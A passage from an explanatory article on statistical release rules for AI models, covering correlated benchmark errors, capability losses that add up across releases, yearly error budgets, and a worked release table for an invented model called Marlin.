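| 0.2 | 11 of 12 | 86% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 0.4 | All 12 | 69% | 4.3 | 62% |

If the tests erred independently, a flawed checkpoint would have a 0.3¹² chance of passing all 12, and the team could expect about 0.0003 false releases. The expected number rises to 0.4 if the correlation between errors is 0.2, and to 4.3 if the correlation is 0.4. A team that assumed a correlation of 0.2 when it was really 0.4 would therefore release more than ten times as many flawed checkpoints as it planned for. This would increase false releases more than relaxing the rule to 11 of 12 would.

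These calculations assume a model of how tests err, and a real set of benchmarks may behave differently. The correlation is also hard to measure, because it describes how far the tests err together on models of the *same* quality. A developer can't estimate it from a leaderboard, where strong models do well on nearly everything. The developer would need a collection of models it already knows to be good or bad. Pollanen also calculates how many flawed models a developer would need to certify a set of tests directly, without assuming a correlation. In one demanding example, the number is about 221,000.

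Adding more tests of the same type is an inefficient solution. For 99% of the released checkpoints to be good, the team would need 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4. Tests that fail for different reasons are more useful. Sun and colleagues' Llama model lost only 2 points on MMLU but 24 on IFEval, and a dozen more multiple-choice tests might also have missed the IFEval loss. Pollanen adds that a rule such as "11 of 12" makes sense only when all the tests are signs of the same thing. A safety requirement has to be a separate check, because under such a rule it could be the one test a model is allowed to fail.

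### Losses that add up over releases

Small permitted losses add up when a developer compares each release only with the one before, a problem medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a tolerance of 5 points. New versions alternated between being 2.5 points worse at detecting illness and 1.25 points better at clearing healthy people, and the reverse. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both abilities decline.

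Comparing every version only with the first has the opposite weakness. When Feng and colleagues simulated software that improved for a while and then got worse, this policy let the software lose its improvement because it was still no worse than the original. Their solution was to test each new version against all earlier approved versions and to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a given period.

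Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, work out how much each choice of reference can protect. They study systems that repeatedly revise themselves, with a rule that decides which revisions to put into use. If the rule compares each skill with the previous version, the permitted losses add up. If it compares each skill with a fixed starting version, the total loss can't exceed

$$t + 2e,$$

where $t$ is the tolerance and $e$ the largest error in any measured score. With a 1-point tolerance and an error of 0.3 points, a skill can fall at most 1.6 points below its starting level, however many revisions follow. Comparing each skill with its best level so far gives the same limit measured from that best level, so it protects later improvements too.

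In simulations where improving one skill often harmed another, the previous-version rule let some skill fall more than 20 points below its start in 20% to 58% of runs. With either a fixed or a best-so-far reference, this happened in fewer than 1%. Hamm and Zhang then had a small language model rewrite its own instructions for six kinds of mathematical puzzle. With no check on individual skills, one skill fell by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average had risen each time. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so testing only the final version would have missed the losses. With a fixed or best-so-far reference, none of 30 runs had such a loss. The previous-version rule also had none in 15 runs, but it accepted only about four changes per run, too few for small losses to build up.

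The stricter checks reduced the average improvement from 44 points to between 34 and 37. The experiment changed only the model's instructions, so it doesn't show how often safety training causes the same problem. But the limit on the total loss doesn't depend on how a developer makes its changes.

The natural fixed reference for measuring the effect of safeguards is the same model without them. The developer should also compare the finished product with the best earlier release on each important skill, because a new model can be worse than an earlier one even without safeguards.

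Zhang and colleagues mention a total budget as an alternative. If the budget is 2 points a year, a developer that has used 0.8 and then 0.7 has 0.5 left. The chances of error also add up. Four releases a year, each tested at 5%, carry up to a 20% chance of at least one wrong release. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the developer can test each release at 1.25%, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.24. In the MMLU example above, that raises the upper bound from 0.8 to 0.9 points, and the model still passes.

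### A worked decision table

The model in this example, Marlin, is invented, and so are all its results. Its developer has chosen one version with new safeguards and will compare it with the same model without them. Before the test, the developer wrote down these limits:

- **Safety:** fewer than 5% of attacks may succeed if the model is open to the public. For vetted customers, whose identity the developer knows and whose use it monitors, the limit is 15%.
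- **Code:** a tolerance of 2 points, on 8,000 tasks.
- **Medicine:** a tolerance of 0.5 points, on 20,000 questions.

The safety test consists of 2,000 attacks. Refusing a harmless question counts as a wrong answer. The table gives five possible test results and the decision that follows from each. The limit applies to the number in brackets, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Result | Successful attacks (%) | Loss on code (points) | Loss on medicine (points) | Decision |
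|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (3.6) | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.3) | **Release** to everyone |
| B | 2.5 (3.1) | 3.1 (3.6) | 0.2 (0.4) | **Revise** the safeguards and test again on new questions |
| C | 3.5 (4.2) | 0.4 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.6) | **Restrict** to programming products for now |
| D | 8.0 (9.0) | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.3) | **Restrict** to vetted customers |
| E | 20.0 (21.5) | 0.1 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.2) | **Withhold** |

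In result B, the lower bound on the loss in code is 2.6 points. The loss is clearly above the tolerance, so testing on more questions would only confirm it. The developer should try a gentler method, such as a lower learning rate or a low-rank update.

Result C is unsettled because the measured loss on medicine is within the tolerance but its upper bound is not. The developer can use the new version in its programming tool and keep the previous release for medical questions, provided that release meets the safety requirement. The measured loss is so close to the tolerance that bringing the upper bound below 0.5 points would take about 114,000 questions, and improving the model is probably cheaper than collecting them.

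Result D meets both tolerances easily but fails the public safety requirement. The developer can still offer this version to vetted customers, but only because it set their 15% limit before the test. If it had chosen that limit after seeing the 9% result, the limit would have been an excuse to release the model.

The developer withholds result E because it fails both safety limits. E has the smallest capability losses in the table, probably because the safeguards changed very little, and it would have ranked first if the developer had compared capability before safety.
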